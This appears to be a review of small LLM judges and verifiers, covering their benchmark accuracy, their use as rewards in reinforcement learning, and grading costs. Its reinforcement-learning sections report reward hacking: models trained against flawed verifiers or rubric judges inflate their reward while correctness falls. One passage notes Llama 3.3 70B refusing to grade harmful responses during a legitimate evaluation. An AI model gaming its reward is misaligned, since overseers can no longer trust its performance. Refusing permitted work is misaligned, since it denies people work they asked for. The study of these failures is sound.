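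Suppose 60% of a model's answers are valid but divide evenly among four different sets. Each set gets 15% of the votes, and a single invalid answer with the other 40% wins the vote. A perfect judge needs only one valid answer among the candidates. With eight candidates, it would succeed 99.9% of the time, since the chance that all eight are invalid is 0.4⁸. In practice, an invalid answer had the most votes in 226 of the 576 groups of candidates that contained at least one valid answer.

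Using a general model as the judge did not solve the problem. The judge received the question, a causal diagram in text form, and the candidate's reasoning. On 1,111 sets of candidates, its choices were valid 27.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the vote. A much larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored only 0.4 points higher than the vote, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 3.0.

This limits the argument that judging without a reference answer favours large models. The judge already had every fact it needed and only had to apply an exact rule, which a program does better. Vaidya and colleagues' checker chose a valid answer 42.1% of the time and took a few milliseconds per candidate on an ordinary processor. It had an advantage on this benchmark because it used the same rule as the final grading, but a similar program for logic puzzles also beat the vote, by 16 to 37 points.

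### Small judges trained without reference answers

The judges in these comparisons were general models, and small models trained for judging do much better. Li, Xin and colleagues also tested Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which rates the quality of a response to a question with a single number. It scored 79.1% on JudgeBench and 86.4% on RewardBench 2, 18 and 20 points more than the untrained Qwen3-32B with its rubrics. Some of this lead may come from the scoring method, since a reward model's finely graded numbers almost never tie. Although Skywork-Reward-V2 scored well on these benchmarks, the language model trained on its ratings did worst of those compared.

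The 79.1% score is no longer remarkable for a small model. Qwen3.5-4B, which was not trained as a judge, scored 81.2% on the JudgeBench pairs in *JudgeProfile*, although the two studies used different selections of pairs.

*JudgeProfile* compares the effects of training and size more directly. Fine-tuning on 35,156 labelled pairs raised Qwen3.5-4B from 63.8% to 72.9%, slightly above the 72.7% scored by Kimi-K3, an untuned model 700 times larger. The training and test pairs came from the same 17 datasets, so the small model could learn the habits of each group of labellers, while Kimi-K3 had no such training. Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between model sizes, reducing the 27B model's lead over the 4B model from 7.0 points to 2.7. But with only 256 labelled pairs from each dataset, the 4B model gained just 1.9 points and the 9B model got slightly worse.

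*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes a much smaller judge, an encoder classifier with 400 million parameters. It is distilled from Weaver, a system that combines the scores of imperfect verifiers, some with 70 billion parameters, into one estimated probability that a response is correct. The classifier learned to predict that probability from the question and response alone, and it kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it judged responses written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

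The 98.2% figure is a share of Weaver's total score, not of its improvement over the baseline. If Weaver raised accuracy from 60% to 70%, a classifier that kept 98.2% of its performance would score 68.7% and lose about an eighth of the gain. The paper describes the classifier as task-specific, so the result doesn't show that it could judge other kinds of question. A model this small cannot store much graduate-level science. It may have learned to recognise signs of a sound solution in one type of response, and those signs may not apply to other types.

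The paper reports that judging 100 responses took 35.35 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations) with the full system and 1.01 with the classifier. That is a reduction of 97%, or a factor of 35, but the paper states it as 99.97%.

Such training can fail, as it did on the causal questions. An 8B model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series picked a valid answer 30.5% of the time, no better than the vote. Vaidya and colleagues also trained a reward model on their exact checker's scores, and on a related task it again did no better than a vote. A small judge apparently learns to imitate a group of other models more easily than it learns a strict logical rule.

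### Specialised judges outside their intended use

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tests what happens when developers give specialised judges new criteria. It compares 37 general models with five specialised ones on 534 items in eight categories. Six categories concern unwanted content, such as harmful advice, personal information or remarks that could damage a brand. The other two are the similarity of two statements and truthfulness, where the judge did have a reference.

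One of the specialised models was Prometheus 2 7B, which had also done badly as a verifier on the xVerify data. The other four were safety filters: Llama Guard 3 8B, Granite 3 Guardian 8B, and the 9B and 27B versions of ShieldGemma. All five had a lower average F1 score than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model given a basic prompt. Both ShieldGemma models did about as well as random guessing, so the 27B version's larger size did not help.

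Granite 3 Guardian, a specialised model, still beat Qwen2.5 7B in four of the six categories Granite was built for. Llama Guard 3 did especially badly on brand damage, a commercial concern rather than a safety one. Biskupski and Kleber conclude that none of the five is suitable as a general-purpose judge.

The test put these models at a disadvantage. The filters are not designed to follow additional instructions, and Prometheus 2 had to give a two-way verdict, which it was not trained to do, usually without the reference answer it normally uses. The baseline, Qwen2.5 7B, was also strong. It was the only general model with at most 8 billion parameters to pass an earlier round of the same study. One person labelled all the items, and some categories are small, with only 34 items for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules). The results are good evidence that these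 judges adapt poorly to new criteria, but weaker evidence about how they rank.

Among the general models, larger ones did better overall. GPT-4o had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and several open models with 32 billion parameters or more came close, as did Qwen2.5 14B. Small models also explained their verdicts less well. Biskupski and Kleber rated 80% to 86% of Qwen2.5 7B's explanations as high quality, compared with up to 98% for GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ. Some of the 7B model's explanations did not match its verdicts.

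The large general model Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to grade harmful responses because its safety training led it to treat the grading task as a harmful request. Content filters blocked so many of the prompts sent to OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini that the study excluded both models.

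## Small judges as the reward signal in training

In reinforcement learning, unlike in benchmark grading, a judge's verdicts change the responses a model gives. The model in training answers each question several times, the judge scores the attempts, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. If the judge wrongly accepts some kind of response, the model learns to produce more of it, so a judging error that was rare in the test set can become common. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore not enough to show how well it will work as a reward. Some small judges have failed badly in this role and others have done well, depending largely on whether the model in training could find and repeat the kinds of responses they wrongly accepted.

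### Why a repeatable error is worse than a random one

Reward hacking means earning a higher reward while doing worse at the real task. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use a definition from Skalse and colleagues: a reward is hackable if one version of a model can earn more of it than another version and yet perform worse. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of each answer supplies the reward.)

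Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly in 1% of its attempts. Another 2% are wrong but share some feature that the judge always mistakes for a correct answer. A second judge also accepts about 2% of the wrong answers, but at random. If each round of training doubles the weight of any response that the judge accepts, ten rounds have these results:

| Share of attempts | Start | After training, random errors | After training, repeatable error |
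|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 89% | 32% |
| Accepted by the judge | 3% | 90% | 97% |

Both judges have the same false positive rate on the starting model's responses, so they would score the same on a fixed test. One judge accepts wrong answers at random, which gives each kind of wrong answer only a slight boost. The other gives full reward to the same kind of wrong answer every time, so those answers increase as fast as the correct ones and stay twice as common as them.

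Correctness still rose in this example, from 1% to 32%. Moya and his co-authors work out when it falls instead. Let p be the share of responses that the judge accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the judge never rejects a correct response, correctness is p(1 − q), and it falls when

p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p)

In the example, q stays at two thirds, so correctness rises with p. Correctness falls when training reduces the share of accepted responses that are correct faster than it increases the number accepted.

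Moya and colleagues produced such a case with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. The model had already seen examples of both correct answers and copied hints. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test questions, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct.

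They also prove that, in general, no one can detect the problem from the training record alone. The prompts, responses, verdicts and model weights would all be the same if every accepted response were correct, so detecting the errors requires outside information about correctness. In the digit task, a modified training method with true labels for about a quarter of the accepted responses reached 95.2% correct.

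### A more accurate verifier that did worse in training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as the outside check. GPT-4o first labeled 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematical training sets. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (F1 of 0.98) on a sample of 1,000 that included some science questions.

The rule-based Math-Verify almost never accepted a wrong answer on these problems, but it rejected 5% to 12% of the correct answers from a strong reasoning model. On a broader set of science questions, it rejected 53%. To recover these answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which a small language model rechecks whatever Math-Verify rejects.

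Their small model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used it both as it was and after fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning raised its average recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% on responses that Math-Verify had not accepted.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward. The table gives the score of the best checkpoint (saved version) from each run. The first two columns show averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third shows accuracy on the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

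| Reward | Trained on DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Trained on Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| With the untrained 1.5B model | 57.3% | not tested | not tested |
| With the fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| With General-Verifier (1.5B) | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

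Training with the untrained verifier produced a better model, even though the fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on the fixed test. GPT-4o regraded responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. On DeepScaleR, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's score for the same model fell steeply. With the untrained verifier, the two scores stayed close. The table understates the damage on DeepScaleR, where accuracy collapsed after the best checkpoint.

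The same gap appeared after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. On WebInstruct-Verified, the model ended training slightly worse than it started. Huang and colleagues report one run for each combination, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance because it recurs on three datasets.

Simple inputs can mislead both small and large judges, including the untrained 1.5B model. That judge's stability may only mean that the model in training never produced such inputs.

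Small size and fine-tuning are not enough to explain the failure, because General-Verifier has the same number of parameters, is also fine-tuned, and beat Math-Verify alone on all three datasets. It was the most lenient judge in Li, Li and colleagues' comparison.

The 3B version of xVerify also remained reliable, with its reward staying within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training on DeepScaleR. The model trained with it reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4% with the untrained hybrid and 17.8% with the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues attribute this to xVerify's direct verdicts, since a response can steer a judge that writes out its reasoning first. That is plausible, but xVerify is also twice as large as the fine-tuned judge and learned from different examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of direct verdicts. General-Verifier also worked well, although it writes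 out its reasoning.

### A weak and a strong judge of open-ended answers

Many questions in medicine and science have no single reference answer to match. Developers can instead have the judge score responses against a rubric. If wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak and a strong judge as the reward signal in training. They checked the judges against a separate panel of three large models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Before training, they measured how often each candidate judge agreed with the panel's majority on individual criteria. "Wrongly credited" is a share of all the judge's verdicts, not a false positive rate.

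| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Under GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply in both fields, while the panel's score for the same responses rose much less and then levelled off. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the reward and the panel's score stayed close together.

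To see what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

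Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge scored 0.316 at the end of training and was still improving. Training a larger model didn't prevent the problem. With GPT-4o-mini as judge in medicine, the wrong share grew by about 25 points whether the trained model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

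The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They marked a criterion as met when the response met only part of it, never stated the required point, or merely covered a related topic.

Size alone does not explain GPT-4o-mini's weakness. GPT-OSS-20B came within two points of the 120B version, and Qwen3-30B-A3B was the worst judge in the table despite having more parameters than GPT-OSS-20B. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model against GPT-OSS-20B, so they measured its agreement with the panel only on a fixed test.

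They also found a warning sign that doesn't need the panel. They had the model being trained answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely the same answers would have been without the rubric. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and under GPT-4o-mini it stopped improving around the middle of training. This doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' proof, because the proof covers every possible pattern of hidden errors, while the warning sign works only if the model can interpret the rubric to some degree.

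Even an accurate judge can apply only the criteria it is given. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a model trained with a strong judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The rubrics rewarded completeness, and the trained model's responses became less concise and less accurate.

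### Small verifiers that improved training

Liu and colleagues used CompassVerifier, which had beaten GPT-4.1 on their test of direct verdicts, as the reward signal for training models on mathematics problems from outside the verifier's own training data. The resulting models did better on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 than models trained with rewards from Math-Verify, general models or other verifiers.

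Benchmark gains alone are weak evidence that a reward is sound, at least for some models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One proposed explanation is that the model had already seen many of the problems. Liu and colleagues compare several rewards, which is more informative than reporting a gain over the starting model, but they don't measure whether reward and correctness diverged.

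TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, checks only the responses that a rule-based checker rejects, as Huang and colleagues' hybrid does. An audit of 226,000 such responses found that 38.5% were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that adding TinyV improved the trained models by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. They also note that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported. A small verifier placed behind a strict checker can still be hacked, because the wrong answers that the checker rejects go to the verifier. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned model failed in this position.

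The gains from a better verifier can also be small. xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed tests, but in one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, it improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Verifier size made a larger difference in experiments by Plesner and colleagues, where training levelled off at a best reward of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

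### Did a 1.7B judge train the best model?

The most surprising result in favour of small judges comes from *EVOLM*. Li and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B model both to answer questions and to write the rubrics for grading the answers. The judge, a separate Qwen3 model, did not change during training. They repeated the experiment with six sizes of judge and tested each trained model on 12 benchmarks. The last two columns below separate the two coding benchmarks from the other ten.

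| Judge | All 12 benchmarks | Two coding benchmarks | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 67.9% | 74.0% | 66.7% |
| 1.7B | 69.3% | 77.4% | 67.7% |
| 4B | 66.5% | 65.2% | 66.7% |
| 8B | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| 14B | 69.0% | 75.9% | 67.6% |
| 32B | 67.7% | 66.6% | 67.9% |

Training with the 1.7B judge produced the best model, although the larger judges were much more accurate on fixed tests. Li and colleagues conclude that the rubric's content matters more than the judge's ability. They suggest that a larger judge can make sense of vague criteria, which gives the rubric writer less reason to be precise.

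That is probably not the main cause, because the trained models don't get steadily worse as the judge grows beyond 1.7B. The 14B judge came within 0.3 points of the 1.7B judge, while the 4B judge did worst. The 1.7B judge's lead comes from coding alone. On the other ten benchmarks, the 32B judge was slightly ahead, and all six scores were within 1.2 points of each other.

Another comparison gives the explanation only weak support. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B judged better with rubrics developed for the 1.7B judge than with rubrics developed for itself, but the difference comes from the Ties category. Without that category, the two averages are 58.4% and 58.1%. Comparing how specific the rubrics became under each judge would test the explanation more directly.

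The settings may also have favoured the 1.7B judge, the default throughout the study. Changing only how often training switched between answers and rubrics moved the average from 67.9% to 69.3%, about half the range across judge sizes. The 0.6B judge, which did no better than guessing on RewardBench 2, still produced a model that scored 67.9%. Much of that score probably reflects what Qwen3-8B could do before this training. The experiment shows that a small judge can be good enough when the rubric states what to look for, but not that a small judge is better than a large one.

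High accuracy on a fixed test did not guarantee good training results either. Skywork-Reward-V2 had scored far above all six judges on the test, but the model trained on its ratings averaged only 59.7%. Li and colleagues see this as a sign of over-optimising a fixed reward, though they did not compare Skywork-Reward-V2's ratings with an outside check during training.

### Which errors do harm

A judge's random errors multiply the training signal by Youden's J, just as they do the differences between models on a benchmark. Training compares each attempt with the others in its group, so the signal depends on how much higher the average reward is for correct responses than for wrong ones. If J is zero, the model learns nothing from the reward, and if J is negative, it learns to prefer wrong answers.

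Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

Errors that a model can reliably trigger are far more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues, also covered in the survey, built a checker that accepted any response containing a particular word. The accuracy of the model trained with it fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When a similar error worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

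Some consistent errors are outside the model's control. If the reference answer to one question is wrong, the model can't earn reward by repeating the same error on other questions. When wrong reference answers were copied from a model's own mistakes, scores fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the reference answers wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. The decline was gradual, with no collapse.

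The model can't exploit a false negative, but false negatives can slow learning and lower the final score. When errors are random, researchers disagree about which type is worse. Rad and colleagues compared judges with the same J of 0.3 on a coding task. The trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, 14.6 when most were false positives, and 20.8 when there were no errors. But Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that Mitsuhashi and colleagues found random false negatives more damaging on GSM8K.

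Overall accuracy is still a rough guide. Gupta and Joshi cite results in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left the trained model worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B are close to these two figures in the rubric study. But a judge's accuracy can change with the model it grades. A verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model and only 17% from a strong one, so accuracy measured on the starting model's responses can soon be out of date as the model improves.

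Arunkumar and colleagues looked for a better measurement to make before training. They chose a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and the program could identify which features of the request determined the outcome. They then trained the model with deliberately flawed verifiers.

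One verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to explain the decision but didn't penalise irrelevant ones, so the model learned to cite almost every feature. Its reward ended at 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact reward raised the true score to 0.87. A verifier that checked only the final decision gave almost every attempt full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

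Verifiers that gave inaccurate scores but ranked responses in nearly the right order did no harm. One of them was a language model acting as judge. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a verifier scores the worse of two responses higher, and whether its scores are too high or too low on average. The verifier that ignored irrelevant features scored the worse response higher 21% of the time. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted which kind of failure would follow, but they did not reliably predict its size. The verifier did damage in all ten repeat runs, but the amount varied with the model and the training set-up.

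## What grading costs and how pipelines combine judges

A reinforcement learning run or a large leaderboard can need millions of verdicts, so a difference of a tenth of a cent per verdict adds up to thousands of dollars. Small judges are usually cheaper than large ones, but the savings depend on how much text each judge reads and writes, and on whether someone has to train the small judge first. Commercial models are now so cheap that a team may never recover the expense of training its own verifier.

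### Prices and computation

Companies that sell access to a model through an API charge by the token. They set one price for input, which the model reads, and another for output, which it writes. For N verdicts,

cost = N × (input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens)

where the token counts are averages per verdict.

For a judge that runs on the evaluator's own hardware, the amount of computation is a rough substitute for the price. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so

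operations per verdict ≈ 2 × active parameters × (tokens read + tokens written)

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues use this formula to compare judges, but they count only the tokens that a judge generates. For a 14-billion-parameter judge that reads 700 tokens and answers with one, their method gives 28 billion operations, while the full formula gives 19.6 trillion. If the judge first writes 300 tokens of reasoning, the computation rises about 300-fold by their method but only 1.4-fold by the full formula. Their chart therefore greatly exaggerates the extra computation that reasoned verdicts need. It distorts the comparison between their classifier and judges that give direct verdicts less, because these models all read the same text and the ratio of their computation is close to the ratio of their sizes. That ratio is about 67 for a 14-billion-parameter judge and the 210-million-parameter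 classifier.

The full formula has its own bias because it assigns the same cost to input and output tokens. A model can process all the input tokens in parallel but has to generate output tokens one at a time, and API prices reflect the difference. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) lists prices for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose output tokens cost between 5 and 6.25 times as much as their input tokens.

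### One million verdicts

Chen and colleagues timed their xVerify models and recorded what they paid for GPT-4o on samples of 200 items from each of four question types. GPT-4o cost $1.48 for 800 direct verdicts and $2.45 for 800 reasoned ones. At those rates, a million verdicts would cost $1,850 if direct and about $3,060 if reasoned.

The cost depends on the mix of questions. At the same rates, a million direct verdicts would cost $3,300 for mathematics and $1,200 for short answers. GPT-4o's direct verdicts on the whole test set, which has a larger share of mathematics, cost $13.09, or about $2,140 per million.

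The 7-billion-parameter xVerify took an average of 66.5 seconds to grade 200 items on one GPU. At that rate, a million verdicts would take about 92 GPU hours, which would cost less than using GPT-4o unless a GPU hour cost more than $20.

Model size had a surprisingly small effect on speed. The 0.5B xVerify would need 55 GPU hours per million verdicts, 60% as many as a model 14 times its size. The 32B version would need about 250, because it ran on two GPUs. The small models probably spent much of their time on fixed overheads, so grading many items at once could considerably reduce their GPU hours.

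Grading time depended more on how much a judge wrote than on its size. JudgeLM 7B took 441 seconds per 200 items and Prometheus 2 7B took 881, although both have about as many parameters as the 7B xVerify. Prometheus 2 had to write detailed feedback before each score, and JudgeLM's prompt called for an explanation after each score.

Newer API models change the comparison. Chen and colleagues do not report token counts, but a million verdicts, each with 680 input tokens and 10 output tokens, would cost $1,850 at GPT-5.4's prices, the same as their GPT-4o bill. The first cost column below assumes those lengths. The other two assume 3,500 input tokens, since the responses in SCI-VerifyBench average 2,980 tokens and the judge's input also includes the question, reference answer and instructions.

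| Model | 680 read, 10 written | 3,500 read, 10 written | 3,500 read, 400 written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $2,190 | $10,650 | $16,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1,850 | $8,900 | $14,750 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $730 | $3,550 | $5,500 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $555 | $2,670 | $4,425 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $149 | $713 | $1,200 |

These costs per million verdicts use the prices in Lail and Markham, whose paper first appeared in April 2026. Both companies have since released newer models, and providers split text into tokens differently, so the figures are only a guide.

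GPT-5.4 nano changes the cost comparison most. At the speed Chen and colleagues measured, the 7B xVerify costs less than nano only if a GPU hour costs under $1.61. Nano may be a worse verifier, and these prices don't measure its accuracy.

### Judges that write a lot

On SCI-VerifyBench, Qwen3-235B wrote about 4,600 tokens per verdict and CompassVerifier 7B about 160, yet their accuracy differed by less than a point. The table shows trillions of operations per verdict for the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested, calculated with both versions of the compute formula and again assuming each judge reads 3,500 tokens.

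| Judge | Accuracy | Tokens written | Operations, writing only | Operations, reading and writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 78.2% | 685 | 4.1 | 25 |
| SCI-Verifier 4B | 85.4% | 485 | 3.9 | 32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 1,467 | 12 | 40 |
| CompassVerifier 7B | 76.3% | 162 | 2.3 | 51 |
| xVerify 8B | 75.2% | 1 | 0.02 | 56 |
| SCI-Verifier 8B | 86.3% | 491 | 7.9 | 64 |
| CompassVerifier 32B | 78.0% | 212 | 14 | 238 |
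| Qwen3-235B | 75.6% | 4,601 | 202 | 356 |

Qwen3-235B needs 89 times as much computation as CompassVerifier 7B if only the tokens the judges write are counted, and seven times as much if the tokens they read are included. The true cost ratio probably lies between these figures. If writing a token costs six times as much as reading one, as in GPT-5.4's prices, the ratio is about 22. It is higher when the graded responses are short, because all judges then have less to read.

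xVerify 8B needs slightly more computation than CompassVerifier 7B, since it has more parameters and reads the same text, although the writing-only count makes it appear to need about 140 times less. A one-token verdict saves time, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to read a long response.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, needed about half as much computation as CompassVerifier 7B even though it generated four times as much text.

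### Labelling, training and upkeep

A specialised verifier has fixed costs before it gives its first verdict, and machine labels are the cheaper part of them. *JudgeLM* reports that 100,000 GPT-4 judgements cost about $4,000 in 2023, or four cents each. GPT-4o later made labels much cheaper. Chen and colleagues used it to label 36,941 training responses twice, with written reasoning. At the rate they paid for reasoned verdicts, that would cost about $230, excluding the examples they later added by rewriting answers.

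Human work costs far more. Eight people spent 15 working days on the xVerify annotations. If they all worked full time, that is 960 hours, or $19,200 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. They labelled both test sets in full, but only the mathematics problems and disputed items in the training set, so much of the expense went into measuring the verifiers rather than training them. Training can be very cheap, since the 210-million-parameter classifier took only 20 GPU hours.

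The judge may also need new training as the models it grades improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using judges that pick the correct one of two responses without a reference answer. They divided nine response-writing models into a weak group, mostly older, and a strong group. The weak models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the strong ones solved 42% to 50%. They then fine-tuned three base models with 8 to 24 billion parameters as judges, using three training methods for each.

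All nine judges trained on weak models' responses were less accurate on strong models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Strong models' mistakes may be harder for any judge to find, so this drop alone does not prove that the judges had gone out of date. Judges trained on the strong models' responses graded those responses 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurately than judges trained on the weak ones, with an average gain of about four points, which is better evidence.

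Verifiers with a reference answer may stay accurate for longer, since they only compare answers. The 210-million-parameter classifier, for example, performed well on output from unfamiliar models, though less well on an unfamiliar response format.

### The break-even volume

Let F be the fixed cost of the small judge, including labels, training and any later retraining. Let c_small and c_large be the costs per verdict of the small judge and its alternative. The two options cost the same when F + N × c_small = N × c_large, which gives the break-even volume:

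N = F/(c_large − c_small)

Below this number of verdicts, it is cheaper to pay for the large model. If c_small is higher than c_large, no volume is enough.

The next table compares the 7B xVerify with three API models, using the shorter of the two text lengths above. At an assumed $3 per GPU hour, the verifier costs $277 per million verdicts. One column assumes a fixed cost of $20,000, roughly the xVerify labelling bill. The other assumes $500, for someone who downloads a finished verifier and only has to check it on a few hundred of their own responses.

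| Alternative | Its cost per million | Saving per million | Break-even, F = $20,000 | Break-even, F = $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1,850 | $1,573 | 12.7 million | 0.3 million |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $555 | $278 | 72 million | 1.8 million |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $149 | none | never | never |

Few evaluation teams need 72 million verdicts, so on price alone it rarely makes sense to train a verifier from scratch when a model like GPT-5.4 mini is good enough. Downloading an existing verifier can pay off quickly. The break-even volume depends on the assumptions. If better batching made xVerify five times faster, it would cost $55 per million verdicts, and the break-even volume would fall from 72 million to 40 million. If responses were five times as long and both models' costs rose in proportion, the break-even volume would fall to a fifth.

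The formula also assumes that the judges are equally accurate. A verifier that saves $278 per million verdicts is not worth using if its mistakes lead a team to choose the wrong model. A team may also want its own verifier even if it saves no money, for example to keep responses private or to make sure that the judge does not change.

The 210-million-parameter classifier is the cheapest judge here to run, since it would take about 56 hours to produce a million verdicts on a laptop processor.

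### Repeated sampling and escalation

An evaluator can also spend money to get better results from cheap judges. One option is to run the same small model several times and average its scores. Another is escalation, in which the small model grades every case and a larger model regrades the uncertain ones. If e is the share of cases escalated, each verdict costs c_small + e × c_large on average, where c_small and c_large are the costs of grading one case with each model.

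Lail and Markham compared these options on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2. The judge scored each question's four responses from 1 to 10, and a tie for the top score counted as an error. They turned off the models' extended reasoning, but the prompt still asked for a short explanation before each score.

They also tried adding one sentence to the prompt that varied by question category. The sentence for mathematics, for example, instructed the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate. In the table, "criterion" refers to this added sentence, and costs are relative to one GPT-5.4 score per response.

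| Method | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, 8 samples | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4, 1 sample | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, 1 sample, criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 8 samples | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 8 samples, criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 8 samples, criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| Extra GPT-5.4 samples where mini varies | 74.9% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4, 8 samples | 81.5% | 5.0 |
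| GPT-5.4, 8 samples, criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Weighted blend of mini and GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 6.1 |

Eight samples from mini with the criterion performed as well as eight from GPT-5.4 without it, at about a quarter of the cost. Three samples gave roughly 70% of the improvement from eight. Smaller models gained more from repeated sampling, with increases of 19.1 points for nano, 14.4 for mini and 9.8 for GPT-5.4.

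Both escalation methods in the table did worse than cheaper alternatives. They used the variation among mini's eight scores as a sign of uncertainty, adding GPT-5.4 samples or giving GPT-5.4 more weight where mini's scores varied more. The relative cost of 1.6 for the first method seems too low, because it needs eight mini samples and at least one GPT-5.4 sample for every response, which should cost at least 2.2.

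Escalation failed partly because mini's variation was a poor guide to its errors. Given one question that mini got right and one that it got wrong, you could use the variation to tell which was which only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Escalation also could not help much, because GPT-5.4 was only 2.3 points more accurate than mini when both gave eight samples. The test set for the two escalation methods had only about 340 questions, so their scores are uncertain by more than four points either way.

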